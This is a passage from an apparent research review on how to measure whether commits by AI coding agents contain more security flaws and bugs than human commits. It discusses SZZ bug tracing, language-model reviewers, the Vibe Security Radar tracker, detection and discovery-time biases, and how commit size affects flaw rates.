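On a standard set of Linux bugs, not limited to vulnerabilities, this approach reached an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the original SZZ and 0.64 for the best method of 2025. Linux is unusually easy because its developers explain in detail how a bug arose. Qi and colleagues tested another method based on a language model, which scored 0.66 on Linux but only 0.37 on their mixed set of projects.

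Accuracy also varies with the programming language. Cao and colleagues' own agent-based version scored 0.74 on C and C++ vulnerabilities but 0.58 and 0.38 on two sets of Java vulnerabilities. All of these tests used C, C++ or Java, but people often use agents to write TypeScript and Python, so accuracy could be quite different in a study of agents.

Even an agent cannot find the commit that introduced a bug if it looks in the wrong files. In 4 of the 13 failures that Risse and Böhme examined, the bug had come from a file that the fix did not touch. A commit can also create a flaw in code that it leaves unchanged. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs. The new code required a different kind of table number, but one existing caller still passed the old kind. If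 a later fix corrects the caller, SZZ will attribute the flaw to whoever wrote the call, although the call was correct when it was written.

### Language models as judges

A language model can read a commit, or a whole application, and look for flaws directly. This method needs neither a published CVE nor a rule for each type of mistake, so it can catch the missing permission checks that scanners miss. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) uses this method on software built mostly by prompting an AI. Several agents audit each application, and a further step removes duplicates and validates their findings.

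Yang and colleagues tested how many real flaws AI reviewers find. They collected 265 changes that had introduced flaws into nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. They gave eight models each change, its commit message and the whole repository, with no hint about the flaw. The best model found 78.1% of the flaws, the weakest found 32.5%, and all eight missed the same 23.

In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained it wrongly. A study that checks only whether a commit is vulnerable, or counts any finding in the right file as correct, would record these errors as successes. False alarms are harder to measure, because an extra finding may be a real flaw that nobody had recorded.

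The software around the model also changes the result. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin found 8.3 percentage points fewer flaws than the same model in the ordinary Codex tool, mostly because it reported nothing, while Anthropic's Defending Code software found 7.7 points more on the tasks it completed. A researcher who switches models or tools halfway through a study could mistake the effect of the switch for a trend in the code.

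Models are better at checking an explanation against a known answer. Yang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to grade the reviews, and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. When the team checked 25 of the disagreements by hand, they agreed with Opus on 21. But the graders had a description of the actual flaw, which a model searching unfamiliar code would not have, so their agreement is weak evidence of how well such a model would do. Both graders are also Anthropic models and may make some of the same mistakes.

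### The Vibe Security Radar

Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab combines tracing with model judges in a public tracker, Vibe Security Radar. It covers vulnerabilities published since May 2025 and works as follows:

1. Collect advisories from public databases and find the commit that fixed each vulnerability.
2. Trace the repaired lines back in the manner of SZZ, using only the files that a language model considers relevant to security. If the trace ends at a squash merge, retrieve the original commits from GitHub.
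3. Check the suspected commits for trailers, bot addresses and other traces of AI tools.
4. Ask a language model what caused the vulnerability and whether the AI-credited commit introduced it.

By 20 March 2026, the Georgia Tech team had linked 74 vulnerabilities to AI tools, out of 43,849 advisories. Its *Bad Vibes* rates 14 of them critical and 25 high-severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reported that the monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and 35 in March. The March figure covers less than three weeks, because the 74 vulnerabilities counted by 20 March include all 35.

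Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told The Register that people should read the 74 cases as a lower bound, not as a ratio, because his team could not detect AI involvement in the other advisories. He gave the example of OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories and whose developers relied heavily on AI. The team could confirm only about 20 cases there because the developers had removed most of the traces. From projects like this, Zhao estimated that the true number was 5 to 10 times higher, or roughly 400 to 700. That estimate is little more than a guess, since few projects depend so much on AI or remove so much of the evidence. OpenClaw alone supplied more than a quarter of the confirmed cases.

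The 74 cases are a lower bound only if all of them are correct. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* reports a precision of about 80% for its first screening. An agent with access to the repository then investigates the remaining cases, which should remove many of the errors, though perhaps not all.

The radar linked 74 of 43,849 advisories to AI tools, or 0.17%. Zhao pointed out that Claude Code alone appeared in more than 4% of public commits, so AI-written code would have to be vastly safer than human code to account for so few vulnerabilities. He did not find that credible and blamed the detection method. He is right that safety can't be inferred from the ratio, but poor detection of AI tools is only part of the reason. The dashboard for 24 March showed 78 AI-linked cases among 46,831 advisories, but only 24% of the advisories had a fix to trace, so the share was about 0.7% of the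 cases the radar could examine. The 4% also describes commits from early 2026, whereas many of the advisories concern older code, written when hardly anyone used agents.

The rise from 6 to 35 doesn't show that agents' commits became riskier either. The monthly count depends on four things:

linked CVEs = agent commits × flaws per commit × share of flaws published that month × share that the radar can link

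The number of flaws counted each month is the product of the number of agent commits already in public code, the risk per commit, and the share of flaws published that month. If the number of agent commits doubled between January and March and the share of flaws published each month tripled, the count would rise sixfold with no change in the risk per commit. The actual increase was slightly less than sixfold.

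### New code and old code

Exposure time is how long code has existed, and so how long others have had to find its flaws. Agent-written code is mostly new, so people have found fewer of its flaws. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that every flaw has the same chance of discovery each month, and that people find half of all flaws within three years. The share found after t months is then

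1 − 2^(−t/36)

Suppose 11% of the flaws in six-month-old agent code have been published as CVEs, compared with 69% of those in five-year-old human code. Even if both had the same number of flaws per line, the human code would have about six times as many published CVEs per line. A researcher who compared only these counts would wrongly conclude that agents write much safer code.

Some flaws are more likely to be found than others. An obvious flaw in a popular library may be found within days, while one in a project with three users may never be found. But wherever discovery takes time, the bias makes newer code look safer, because people have had less time to find its flaws. To reduce this bias, researchers can count only the flaws found within a fixed period after each commit, such as the first six months.

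That correction works only if the search for flaws stays equally intense, and in 2026 it did not. Segal and colleagues collected all the advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026. They found 10,492 from 2026, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 in each of the three previous years. The monthly number never exceeded 422 in 2025, but ranged from 1,366 to 1,704 between March and July 2026.

More flawed code could explain some of the growth in reported vulnerabilities, but better searching probably explains a lot of it. The research group Epoch AI counted about 1,500 high-severity and critical CVEs from 21 organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. According to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*, the surge began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Any flaws reported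 since then in code written years earlier already existed before the surge.

Suppose that, in the simple model, people search four times as intensely and find half of all flaws within nine months instead of three years. They would then find 37% of the flaws in new code within six months, rather than 11%. Code from 2026 would appear to have more than three times as many flaws as code from 2023 did at the same age, even if the actual number were the same. A project that adopted an agent in late 2025 could therefore see its CVE count jump the next year for reasons unrelated to the agent.

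Comparing agent and human commits from the same weeks deals with both problems if people search the two kinds of code equally hard, but they may not. OpenClaw had 629 of the reviewed advisories by September, more than any other project, and a well-known product built with AI attracts people who want to find flaws in it. Automated searches of old, widely used software would instead find mainly human mistakes.

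Review delays also distort the counts. For advisories that a project had already published on GitHub, the median wait for GitHub's own review grew from 0.4 days in January to 41.4 days in September. Counts of reviewed advisories for late summer 2026 therefore leave out many that were still awaiting review.

### Agents also repair flaws

Segal and colleagues searched the histories of 7,643 repositories for traces of agents and checked whether any of the commits cited in security advisories carried one. After removing 29 advisories in which the supposed agent was a person named Devin, they were left with 469 that showed evidence of an agent. In 448 of these, a cited commit credited an agent directly. In the other 21, the commit only added an instruction or configuration file for one.

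Of the 469 advisories, 431 date from 2026, when they made up 4.1% of all advisories. From July to September, their monthly share was between 6.4% and 9.9%. About half were of high or critical severity, similar to other advisories from the same months, so agents were not working only on trivial flaws.

A credit does not show whether the repair was good. An advisory may cite a test or release commit alongside the fix, and the team did not separate these from the fixes. The search also missed every agent that left no trace.

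The 469 repairs and the radar's 74 introductions are not directly comparable, so they don't show that agents fix six times as many vulnerabilities as they cause. The repair count covers six more months, including the busiest ones. Repairs are also much easier to find, because the advisory links straight to the fix, while an introduction is counted only if every step of the tracing succeeds. Finally, every fix for a recent advisory is fairly recent, but the flaw may date from before agents existed.

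Agents can remove flaws as well as add them, so a study that counts only introductions cannot measure the net effect. Subtracting every repair can overstate the benefit, because maintainers might have made some of those repairs anyway. Suppose that over a year, an agent adds five flaws that a project would not otherwise have had and repairs eight old ones, six of which the maintainers would have fixed by the end of the year. Counting only introductions gives five extra flaws, and subtracting all eight repairs gives three fewer. Only two of the repairs would not have happened otherwise, so the project actually ends the year with three more flaws than it would have had without the agent.

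## Do commits credited to agents contain more flaws than human commits?

Studies of this question conflict, partly because some count ordinary bugs, others count scanner warnings, and very few count vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari et al., 2026) gives examples of all three. The ordinary bug was in Firecrawl, a web-scraping tool, where Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable, so the program failed whenever it reached that line. In another project, Copilot wrote code that ran a system command through the shell. Scanners warn about this method because an attacker can add commands if untrusted text reaches the shell, but this command was fixed text, so there was nothing to exploit. In a Microsoft data tool, Copilot inserted a table name supplied by the user directly into a database query, which an attacker could have exploited.

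Several of the studies also have no human code for comparison, so they can't show whether agents' commits contain more or fewer flaws than people's.

### Counts with no human baseline

Liu and colleagues examined 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Each commit named Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin in its account, author details or co-author trailer. The team ran scanners on the changed Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files before and after each commit and found 484,366 new issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but rarely break it. Another 22,687 were security warnings, which came from 5,142 commits, or 1.7% of those examined.

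Two rules, about file paths and text formatting, produced 59% of the security warnings. The patterns they flag are usually harmless unless an outsider controls the text involved. The team checked 99 issues of all kinds by hand and judged 85.9% of them real. If security warnings were as common in this sample as among all issues, the team checked only about five security warnings.

Liu and colleagues also looked for each issue in the latest version of its project and found that 22.7% were still there. This figure mostly reflects code smells, and it counts an issue as gone even if someone deleted the whole file for other reasons. The share was about the same for issues less than three months old (21.3%) as for those more than nine months old (22.8%), which suggests that most issues that disappear do so early. It is hard to say whether 22.7% is high without a comparable figure for human commits.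 Earlier research they cite found that code smells in human-written code also last a long time.

The agents introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. This is weak evidence of harm, because anyone who adds more code than they delete will probably add more warnings than they remove. The team also left out commits that only deleted code, which can remove warnings but not add any. They chose not to compare agents with humans because commits without an AI credit may contain hidden AI work. This is a reasonable worry, but without that comparison their data cannot show whether agents' commits contain more flaws than human commits.

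In *The Quiet Contributions*, Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) studied 4,762 agent pull requests that people had merged or closed without comment in popular Python projects. Codex wrote 4,557 of them. In 98.53% of cases, the pull request caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities that Semgrep reported. The remaining 1.5% is close to the rate that Liu and colleagues found, where 1.7% of commits added at least one warning. The newer result sounds much more reassuring because it is given as the share of changes with no effect, while Liu and colleagues reported a total. Most human changes probably have no effect on the count either.

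A net count can also hide changes that cancel out. Among Cursor's accepted pull requests, 9.8% introduced a warning about unlimited use of resources and the same share removed one. Most of the other agents showed similar matches. Hasan and colleagues checked these cases by hand and attributed them to coincidence. An error in matching warnings between the old and new code seems more likely to explain so many equal pairs, because a warning on a moved line can be counted as both fixed and new.

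*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) found security smells, which are patterns that may weaken security, in 38.9% of the pull requests it took from AIDev. Hasan and colleagues also drew on AIDev, but Semgrep's count changed in only 1.5% of their pull requests. Sakib and colleagues used a language model as the judge, backed by manual analysis, and 82.3% of the smells were supply chain issues, which concern the outside code and build tools that a project relies on. The difference between the two results therefore comes more from what each team counted than from the agents.

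Sakib and colleagues also looked for genuine leaked secrets in 4,022 agent pull requests. Human collaborators had introduced 67.6% of them, and 81.1% got past both automated checks and human reviewers and were merged. Comparing human and agent leak rates also requires knowing what share of the commits each made. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that agents other than Codex made an average of 78.8% of the commits in their pull requests. If the same share applied to the pull requests Sakib and colleagues studied, a human commit would have been nearly eight times as likely to leak a secret as an agent commit. But people usually supply the real credentials, so they have more chances to leak them, and a person may also commit a line that an agent wrote.

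The oldest of these datasets has little to do with agents. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for code comments such as "by ChatGPT" and collected 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files. Most were credited to ChatGPT, from which people typically copied code by hand. CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, found 4,241 CWE instances in 861 (12.1%) of the 7,117 files they could analyse. Schreiber and Tippe did not compare these files with human code, leaving that to future work.

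Even the study's ranking of AI tools depends on how the flaw rate is calculated. The study reports one CWE instance per 1,739 lines of Copilot's Python code and one per 399 lines of ChatGPT's, which makes Copilot look much safer. Dividing total lines by total instances gives one per 163 lines for Copilot and one per 229 for ChatGPT, which reverses the ranking. The same reversal occurs in JavaScript and TypeScript. The published figures may be averages over files, which would give a short file as much weight as a long one.

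### Matched code from the same projects

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, relied on code comments too, but they also compared AI code with human code. They searched code from up to the end of 2025 for comments mentioning any of 11 AI tools and worked out which function or file each comment described. Manual checks confirmed that 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files were credited to AI.

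For each piece of AI code, the team looked for up to two pieces of human code in the same project and language, of similar length and from a nearby folder. The human code had to predate the project's first visible use of AI, which makes hidden AI help unlikely. It also had to come from a period when the project's size was stable, so that the team wouldn't compare AI code with immature early code. They found matches for 36,855 functions and other small units, and for 7,471 whole files.

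CodeQL raised 26% fewer alerts per 1,000 lines for AI code than for human code (10.04 against 13.56). But the most common alerts in both groups were for unused values and code that never runs, which are seldom security problems. These made up 44.6% of the AI group's alerts and 51.0% of the human group's. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.514 per 1,000 lines for AI code and 0.52 for human code, so there is little sign that the AI code was safer.

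The results also differed by language, even though the overall rates were equal. AI code had more high-risk alerts than human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python. A study with a different mix of languages could therefore find a higher rate for either AI or human code.

The human code contained more hard-coded secrets than the AI code, but it was also older, so the difference could partly reflect changes in how developers handle passwords and keys. Most of the AI code came from chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the results may not apply to agents that edit and commit code themselves.

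Mao and colleagues then tracked the files from each commit. There was little difference between AI and human commits after seven days. Over 30 and 90 days, people changed the files from AI commits more often, and a later fix was slightly more likely, even though the AI commits had fewer scanner alerts at the start.

### Bugs traced to merged pull requests

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (July 2026), Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones in popular Python projects. They divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts and drew as many human pull requests as agent ones from each part, so both groups had roughly the same time for bugs to surface.

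They searched commit messages for words such as "bug", "fail" and "fix", then applied SZZ to the fixes to identify the commits that introduced the bugs. Agent pull requests were less likely to contain a bug-introducing commit in all four parts. The difference was statistically significant only in the last part (p = 0.021), and even there it was very small. With four independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 8% of the time.

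The tracing adds a lot of noise. In an earlier test, the SZZ software that the team used had a precision of 0.39, so about six in ten of the commits it flagged were wrongly flagged. If such errors are equally common among agent and human commits, they make the two groups look more alike than they are. Hidden agent work in the human group would have the same effect, and people used agents in all of these projects.

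The agents' bug rate also fell between the second and third parts. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers had learned to use agents better or that the agents had improved. A simpler explanation is that people had less time to find bugs in the newer pull requests, since data collection ended in November 2025. This difference in time affects comparisons between periods much more than the comparison of agents with humans in the same period.

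The safest reading is that agent pull requests contained about as many ordinary bugs as human ones. The study did not measure vulnerabilities.

### Vulnerabilities labelled by a classifier

In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs (published vulnerabilities), along with changes to the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects from 2022 to mid-2025. They used a classifier, rather than commit credits, to decide whether AI or a person had written the code.

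The classifier was right 71.8% of the time on a test set with equal amounts of AI and human code. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly labelled about 29% of the human code as AI. In the 1,000 popular projects, it labelled 25.4% of Java files and 27.3% of C files as AI, which is less than it would label at that error rate if humans had written all the code.

The classifier may make even more errors on newer code. The human code in its test set came from 2008 to 2010, and the AI code came from short programming tasks that the team had given to language models. In real projects, the classifier attributed 60 to 68% of contributions in 2022 to AI, although ChatGPT only appeared late that year.

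Wang and colleagues attribute more than 75% of the vulnerabilities to humans. The remaining share is again smaller than the classifier's false-alarm rate, so it could all be human code. The paper's findings on fixes also contradict each other. In one analysis, AI's share of vulnerable code is larger than its share of fixes in every language, by between 0.4 percentage points in Rust and 7.6 in C#. In another, AI's share of fixes is larger than its share of newly introduced vulnerabilities for most of the period.

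The vulnerabilities attributed to AI and to humans were about equally severe, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1 out of 10. Attackers could exploit 86.8% of the vulnerabilities attributed to AI over a network, compared with 80.8% of those attributed to humans. This difference could come from how the classifier assigned labels, because it applied the AI label most often to TypeScript and C#, which developers often use for web applications.

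### The census's defect ratio

The result most favourable to agents comes from the World of Code census. Khosravani and Mockus started from bug fixes made by humans and checked who had made the previous commit to the same file. They then calculated

defect ratio = share of human fixes that follow an agent commit / agent's share of all commits in the project

The ratio is the share of human fixes that came directly after an agent commit to the same file, divided by the agent's share of the project's commits. If those shares were 10% and 30%, the ratio would be 0.33. A ratio of 1 would be expected if agent commits were as likely as others to precede a fix. The census found ratios of 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for the open-source agent OpenHands, and 0.56 for Aider.

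Khosravani and Mockus also found bug-fix keywords in 55.4% of Claude Code's commits and 41.8% of human commits in the same projects, with a similar gap for the other two agents. Agents might be fixing bugs they had caused, or developers might be giving them more repair work. If agents caused unusually many bugs, their commits should precede human fixes more often than chance predicts. In data with over 60 million bug fixes, all three agents' commits did so less often than chance, so Khosravani and Mockus favour the explanation that developers give agents more repair work.

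The researchers attributed each bug to the previous commit to the file, but that commit may not have caused it, so they tested this shortcut against line-level SZZ on 357 pairs of fixes and files. The two methods agreed on whether an agent or a human was responsible in 99% of cases. The shortcut attributed 2.0% of cases to agents and line-level SZZ attributed 1.1%, which suggests that more precise tracing would make the ratios even lower.

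The shortcut attributed seven of the 357 cases (2.0%) to agent commits, and the other method attributed four (1.1%). The methods therefore agreed on at most four of the shortcut's seven agent cases, which matter most here. Nearly all their agreement concerns human commits, and two methods that attributed every case to a human would have agreed perfectly. Both methods also start from the same human fixes, so the check can't reveal a bias in which fixes the census counted.

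One such bias comes from including commits made before a project adopted an agent. Consider a hypothetical project with 1,000 human commits before adoption, and 500 human and 500 agent commits afterwards, so that the agent made 25% of all commits. Suppose that agents and humans make mistakes equally often and that one in five human commits fixes a bug. Humans then make 200 fixes before adoption, none of which can follow an agent commit, and 100 afterwards. If half of the later fixes follow an agent commit, those 50 are 16.7% of all 300 fixes. Dividing 16.7% by the agent's 25% share of commits gives a ratio of 0.67.

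Bugs in new code also take time to find. If half of the later fixes are to files that nobody has changed since adoption, only 25 fixes follow an agent commit. The ratio is then 0.33, the same as Claude Code's, even though the agent is no better than the humans. This assumes that the agent's share covers the project's whole history, as the census's definition suggests. Counting only the commits and fixes after adoption would still give a ratio of 0.5.

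The other bias comes from leaving out fixes made by agents. A developer who notices an agent's mistake often asks the agent to repair it. Suppose an agent and the humans on a project each make half of the commits and each introduce 100 bugs. The agent later repairs 80 of its own bugs and 20 of the humans', and the humans repair the other 100, of which 20 came from the agent. The agent made 50% of the commits but caused 20% of the bugs that humans fixed, so its ratio is 0.4.

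If the agent introduced 200 bugs and still repaired 80% of them, humans would fix 40 agent bugs and 80 of their own. The ratio would be 0.67, and an agent twice as faulty as the humans would still appear safer. Nobody knows how often agents repaired their own bugs in the census projects, but counting fixes by anyone would remove the problem.

Missing data could lower the ratios further. Between 15% and 46% of the later commits are absent from the archive, so the census often identifies the wrong previous commit. When a recent commit is missing, the census uses an older one, which is more likely to be human. Khosravani and Mockus call the defect ratios their weakest evidence on quality. The ratios are compatible with agents introducing fewer bugs than humans, as many, or more.

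Reverts, which undo an earlier commit, avoid the uncertain step of tracing a bug to its source. The results are mixed:

| Agent | Agent commits reverted | Human commits reverted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.68 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 1.34 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.18 |

Khosravani and Mockus suggest that people use OpenHands more in new projects, where they experiment more. A low revert rate may also mean that developers fixed bad code in a later commit, or removed the commit from the history before publishing it. Reverts happen for many reasons other than bugs, and few of them concern security.

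### Which disagreements remain?

| Study | Sample | Source of AI label | Flaw measure | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Tippe | 7,117 files | Code comments | CWE instances from CodeQL | None | Found in 12.1% of files |
| Liu and colleagues | 302,579 commits | Accounts, author details, trailers | New scanner warnings | None | Security warnings in 1.7% of commits |
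| Hasan and colleagues | 4,762 pull requests | AIDev | Net change in Semgrep warnings | None | No net change in 98.53% |
| Sakib and colleagues | 4,022 pull requests | AIDev | Security smells and secrets | Human collaborators, for secrets | Smells in 38.9%; humans introduced 67.6% of secrets |
| Mao and colleagues | 36,855 code units and 7,471 files | Code comments | CodeQL alerts per 1,000 lines | Older code from the same projects | 10.04 for AI, 13.56 for humans; high-risk alerts equal |
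| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | 4,550 pull requests | Branches, accounts, messages | Bugs traced with SZZ | Pull requests from the same projects and periods | Slightly fewer for agents |
| Wang and colleagues | Over 7,000 CVE-linked changes | Classifier | Published vulnerabilities | Code classified as human | Over 75% attributed to humans |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits by three agents | Accounts, messages, author names | Commits before human bug fixes | Agent's share of commits | Ratios of 0.33 to 0.56 |

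The results of the four studies with little or no human comparison range from 1.5% to 38.9%, mostly because the teams counted different problems in files, commits or pull requests. None of these percentages conflicts with the others.

The conflicting scanner results are harder to reconcile. In SWE-chat's session logs, commits written almost entirely by agents had about four times as many new Semgrep findings per 1,000 lines as human-written commits. Mao and colleagues found fewer alerts overall in AI code than in human code, but equally many high-risk ones. Their AI code came mostly from chatbots, their human code was older, and many of the CodeQL alerts were unrelated to security. Any of these could explain part of the gap, but nobody has run the same scanner on both datasets to find out how much.

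The evidence on ordinary bugs is also mixed. Mao and colleagues found that slightly more fixes followed AI commits, but they compared AI code with older human code and followed it for up to 90 days. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found slightly fewer bugs in agent pull requests. They compared pull requests from the same period, but used an error-prone method to trace bugs. Both differences are small enough that these choices of method could reverse them. The census found a much larger difference, but its method could produce the same ratios even if agents and humans were equally careful.

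For exploitable vulnerabilities, only Wang and colleagues compare AI with human code, and their classifier makes too many mistakes to show which has more.

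## How much of the difference comes from commit size?

A commit that adds 100 lines is more likely to contain a flaw than one that adds 50, even if every line is equally safe. Agent-credited commits tend to be larger than human ones, so a study that counts flawed commits can find a gap between agents and humans even when their code has the same rate of flaws per line.

### The arithmetic

Let h be the probability that an added line introduces a flaw, and n the number of lines a commit adds. Each line is sound with probability 1 − h. If flaws occur independently, all n lines are sound with probability (1 − h)^n, so

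P(at least one flaw) = 1 − (1 − h)^n

With h = 0.0003, a 50-line commit has a 1.5% chance of containing a flaw and a 100-line commit has a 3.0% chance. Doubling the size nearly doubles the rate per commit as long as the probabilities are small. For huge commits, doubling the size has a smaller proportional effect, raising the chance from 78% at 5,000 lines to 95% at 10,000.

Real flaws cluster in the same commits. Liu and colleagues' scanners raised security warnings in 1.7% of agent-credited commits, with an average of more than four warnings per flagged commit. If the same warnings had been scattered at random over commits of equal size, about 7% of the commits would have had at least one. Clustering lowers the share of flawed commits, but size still has an effect because a longer commit has more places where a cluster can start.

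### How large are agents' commits?

Robbes and colleagues measured commits in projects that had both agent files and agent-credited work. The median human commit added 11 lines and the median agent-assisted commit added 31. A quarter of the agent-assisted commits added at least 114 lines, compared with 41 for humans. If h were 0.0003 for both groups, the median agent-assisted commit would be 2.8 times as likely to have a flaw as the median human commit (0.93% versus 0.33%), with no difference in code quality.

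Khosravani and Mockus found a smaller gap for OpenHands, with a median of 52 added lines against 28 for humans in the same projects. They sampled only 41 agent commits and 58 human ones. The agent's mean was 8.1 times the human mean, but a few extreme commits, including one of 143,802 lines, distorted it. Commits of more than 100 lines made up 34% of the agent's sample (14 commits) and 24% of the human one (also 14), a difference that chance could easily produce.

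Outliers are a problem in larger samples too. Robbes and colleagues also drew 790 Claude Code commits at random. The median commit added 70 lines, but the mean was 3,743 because one commit added 1.6 million. That outlier can count as at most one flawed commit, but it supplies more than half of the lines used to calculate a rate per line.

The size gap doesn't extend to all AI-written code. Mao and colleagues found that commits containing AI code, mostly from chatbots, changed fewer lines and files than human commits, probably because people pasted in one function at a time.

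The evidence from pull requests is also mixed. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot, 2026) compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 human ones. Its totals imply an average of 18 commits per agent pull request and fewer than 5 per human one, though a few very large pull requests could account for much of the difference. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared agent and human pull requests from the same projects and periods and found negligible differences in the number of commits and changed files.

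### Do agents write more for the same task?

Unlike these comparisons, benchmarks hold the task constant. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from Python projects, each with the patch (set of changes) that a developer wrote to resolve it. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) compares those patches with successful ones from 18 models. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer.

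Most of that excess was in test files. Without them the ratio was 1.09, and for program code alone it was 0.86, so agents typically wrote slightly less code than the developers. The 2.33 figure also exaggerates the gap, because it counts the agents' tests while the developer patch contains only source changes.

Goel and colleagues then removed the blocks of an agent's patch one at a time and reran the task's tests to see whether each block was necessary. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the unnecessary edits were tests and 13% were documentation. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks that mostly involve building features, 58% of the unnecessary edits were code. Agents may therefore add mostly harmless lines when they fix small bugs, but more lines that could contain a vulnerability when they build features.

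Whether agents write more unnecessary code than developers depends on the check. Using only the task's tests, 88.7% of the code blocks in an average agent patch were necessary, compared with 86.4% for developers. A stricter check that also compared the program's behavior with and without each block put the figures at 92.5% for agents and 97.0% for developers. Most of the blocks that the tests did not require still changed what the program did, so reviewers can't assume they are unnecessary.

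Two other studies of the same kind of benchmark report larger patches. *Refine After Generation* (2026) found that all 28 agent systems it tested changed more lines than the developers, and the median excess was 122%. The four systems with the largest excess, each more than 1,000%, also added the most auxiliary files. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) excluded new files and anything not written in Python. Even so, every model wrote a patch more than 1.5 times as long as the developer's on over 15% of the tasks it solved, and newer models tended to do so more often. This is compatible with Goel and colleagues' ratio of 0.86, since a typical patch can be short while a minority are very long.

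### Why dividing by lines is not enough

Reporting flaws per 1,000 lines instead of per commit adjusts for commit size, but it treats every line as equally likely to contain a flaw.

Tests, generated files and boilerplate add many lines that are unlikely to contain a vulnerability. Suppose a person and an agent each complete 100 tasks and each introduce 3 vulnerabilities. The person writes 50 lines per task, and the agent writes the same 50 lines plus 100 lines of tests. The person's rate is 0.6 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines and the agent's is 0.2, although the two programs are equally vulnerable. In Goel and colleagues' SWE-bench data, 60% of the lines that agents changed were in test files. If those lines contained no vulnerabilities, counting them would divide the agents' rate by 2.5. Comments have a similar effect, and Mao and colleagues found a higher proportion of them in AI-written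 files.

Excluding test files from the count would be wrong for secrets, however, because a working password in a test is as useful to an attacker as one in the main program. The right denominator therefore depends on the kind of flaw.

Flaws also concentrate in certain parts of a program. Twenty lines that check a login may carry more risk than 2,000 lines of page layout. A difference in flaws per line can therefore come entirely from which parts of the program the agent worked on.

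Some of the risk may not depend on a commit's length. A commit that makes a new page public creates a risk however few lines it contains. Suppose each commit brings 0.005 flaws regardless of length, plus 0.0002 per line, no matter who writes it. A 50-line commit then has 0.30 flaws per 1,000 lines and a 100-line commit has 0.25, so the larger commit looks safer.

The choice of denominator also matters when comparing AI tools. The tools differed widely in Schreiber and Tippe's published figures for lines per flaw, but within each programming language, similar shares of their files contained a flaw.

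### Squash merges change the unit

Dividing by commits is also a problem because the amount of work in a commit varies. Bock and colleagues examined eight well-known projects that squash at least some of their pull requests. Between 35% and 65% of the merged pull requests contained more than one commit, and the largest contained 9,187.

If each line has a 0.0003 chance of containing a flaw (h = 0.0003), a 20-line commit has a 0.6% chance of containing one. Squashing five such commits into one produces a 100-line commit with a 3.0% chance, so the rate per commit is five times higher for the same code. If a project squashes its agents' pull requests but lets maintainers commit directly to the main branch, its agents will look worse for this reason alone.

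Squashing also affects which commits count as the agent's. Robbes and colleagues had to label a whole squashed commit as AI-assisted if any part of it was, and they warn that this can inflate the size of agent contributions. The formula for flaws applies here too. If one commit in ten, chosen at random, credits an agent, a squash of five commits has a 41% chance of including at least one credit (1 − 0.9^5). If the credit survives the merge, large squashed commits are more likely to end up in the agent group just because they are large.

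### When to hold size fixed

Researchers can also compare agent and human commits of similar length, or include length in a regression. Whether they should depends on why the agent's commits are longer. Imagine a study that finds flaws in 3.0% of agent commits, all 100 lines long, and in 1.5% of human commits, all 50 lines long. Two quite different situations would produce these results:

| | Agents get bigger tasks | Agents write more for the same task |
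|---|---|---|
| Lines a person would have needed for the agents' tasks | 100 | 50 |
| Flaw rate if a person had done those tasks | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| True effect of using the agent | None | +1.5 points |
| Observed difference per commit | +1.5 points | +1.5 points |
| Difference at equal length | None | None |

If people give agents bigger tasks, commit size is a confounder, and researchers should hold it fixed. Otherwise, the difference per commit would include the effect of task size. If the agent writes longer changes for the same task, size is a mediator, meaning a step through which the agent affects the outcome, and holding it fixed removes part of the agent's effect. The commit data are identical in both cases, so no statistical test on them can distinguish the two.

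Adjusting for a mediator can make an effect look larger, or even reverse it, when the path through the mediator and the remaining paths work in opposite directions. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) simulates an example in which smoking is a mediator between education and breast cancer. Higher education raised the risk of cancer by 2 percentage points overall, but by 13 points after adjustment for smoking, because education also reduced smoking and the adjustment removed that benefit.

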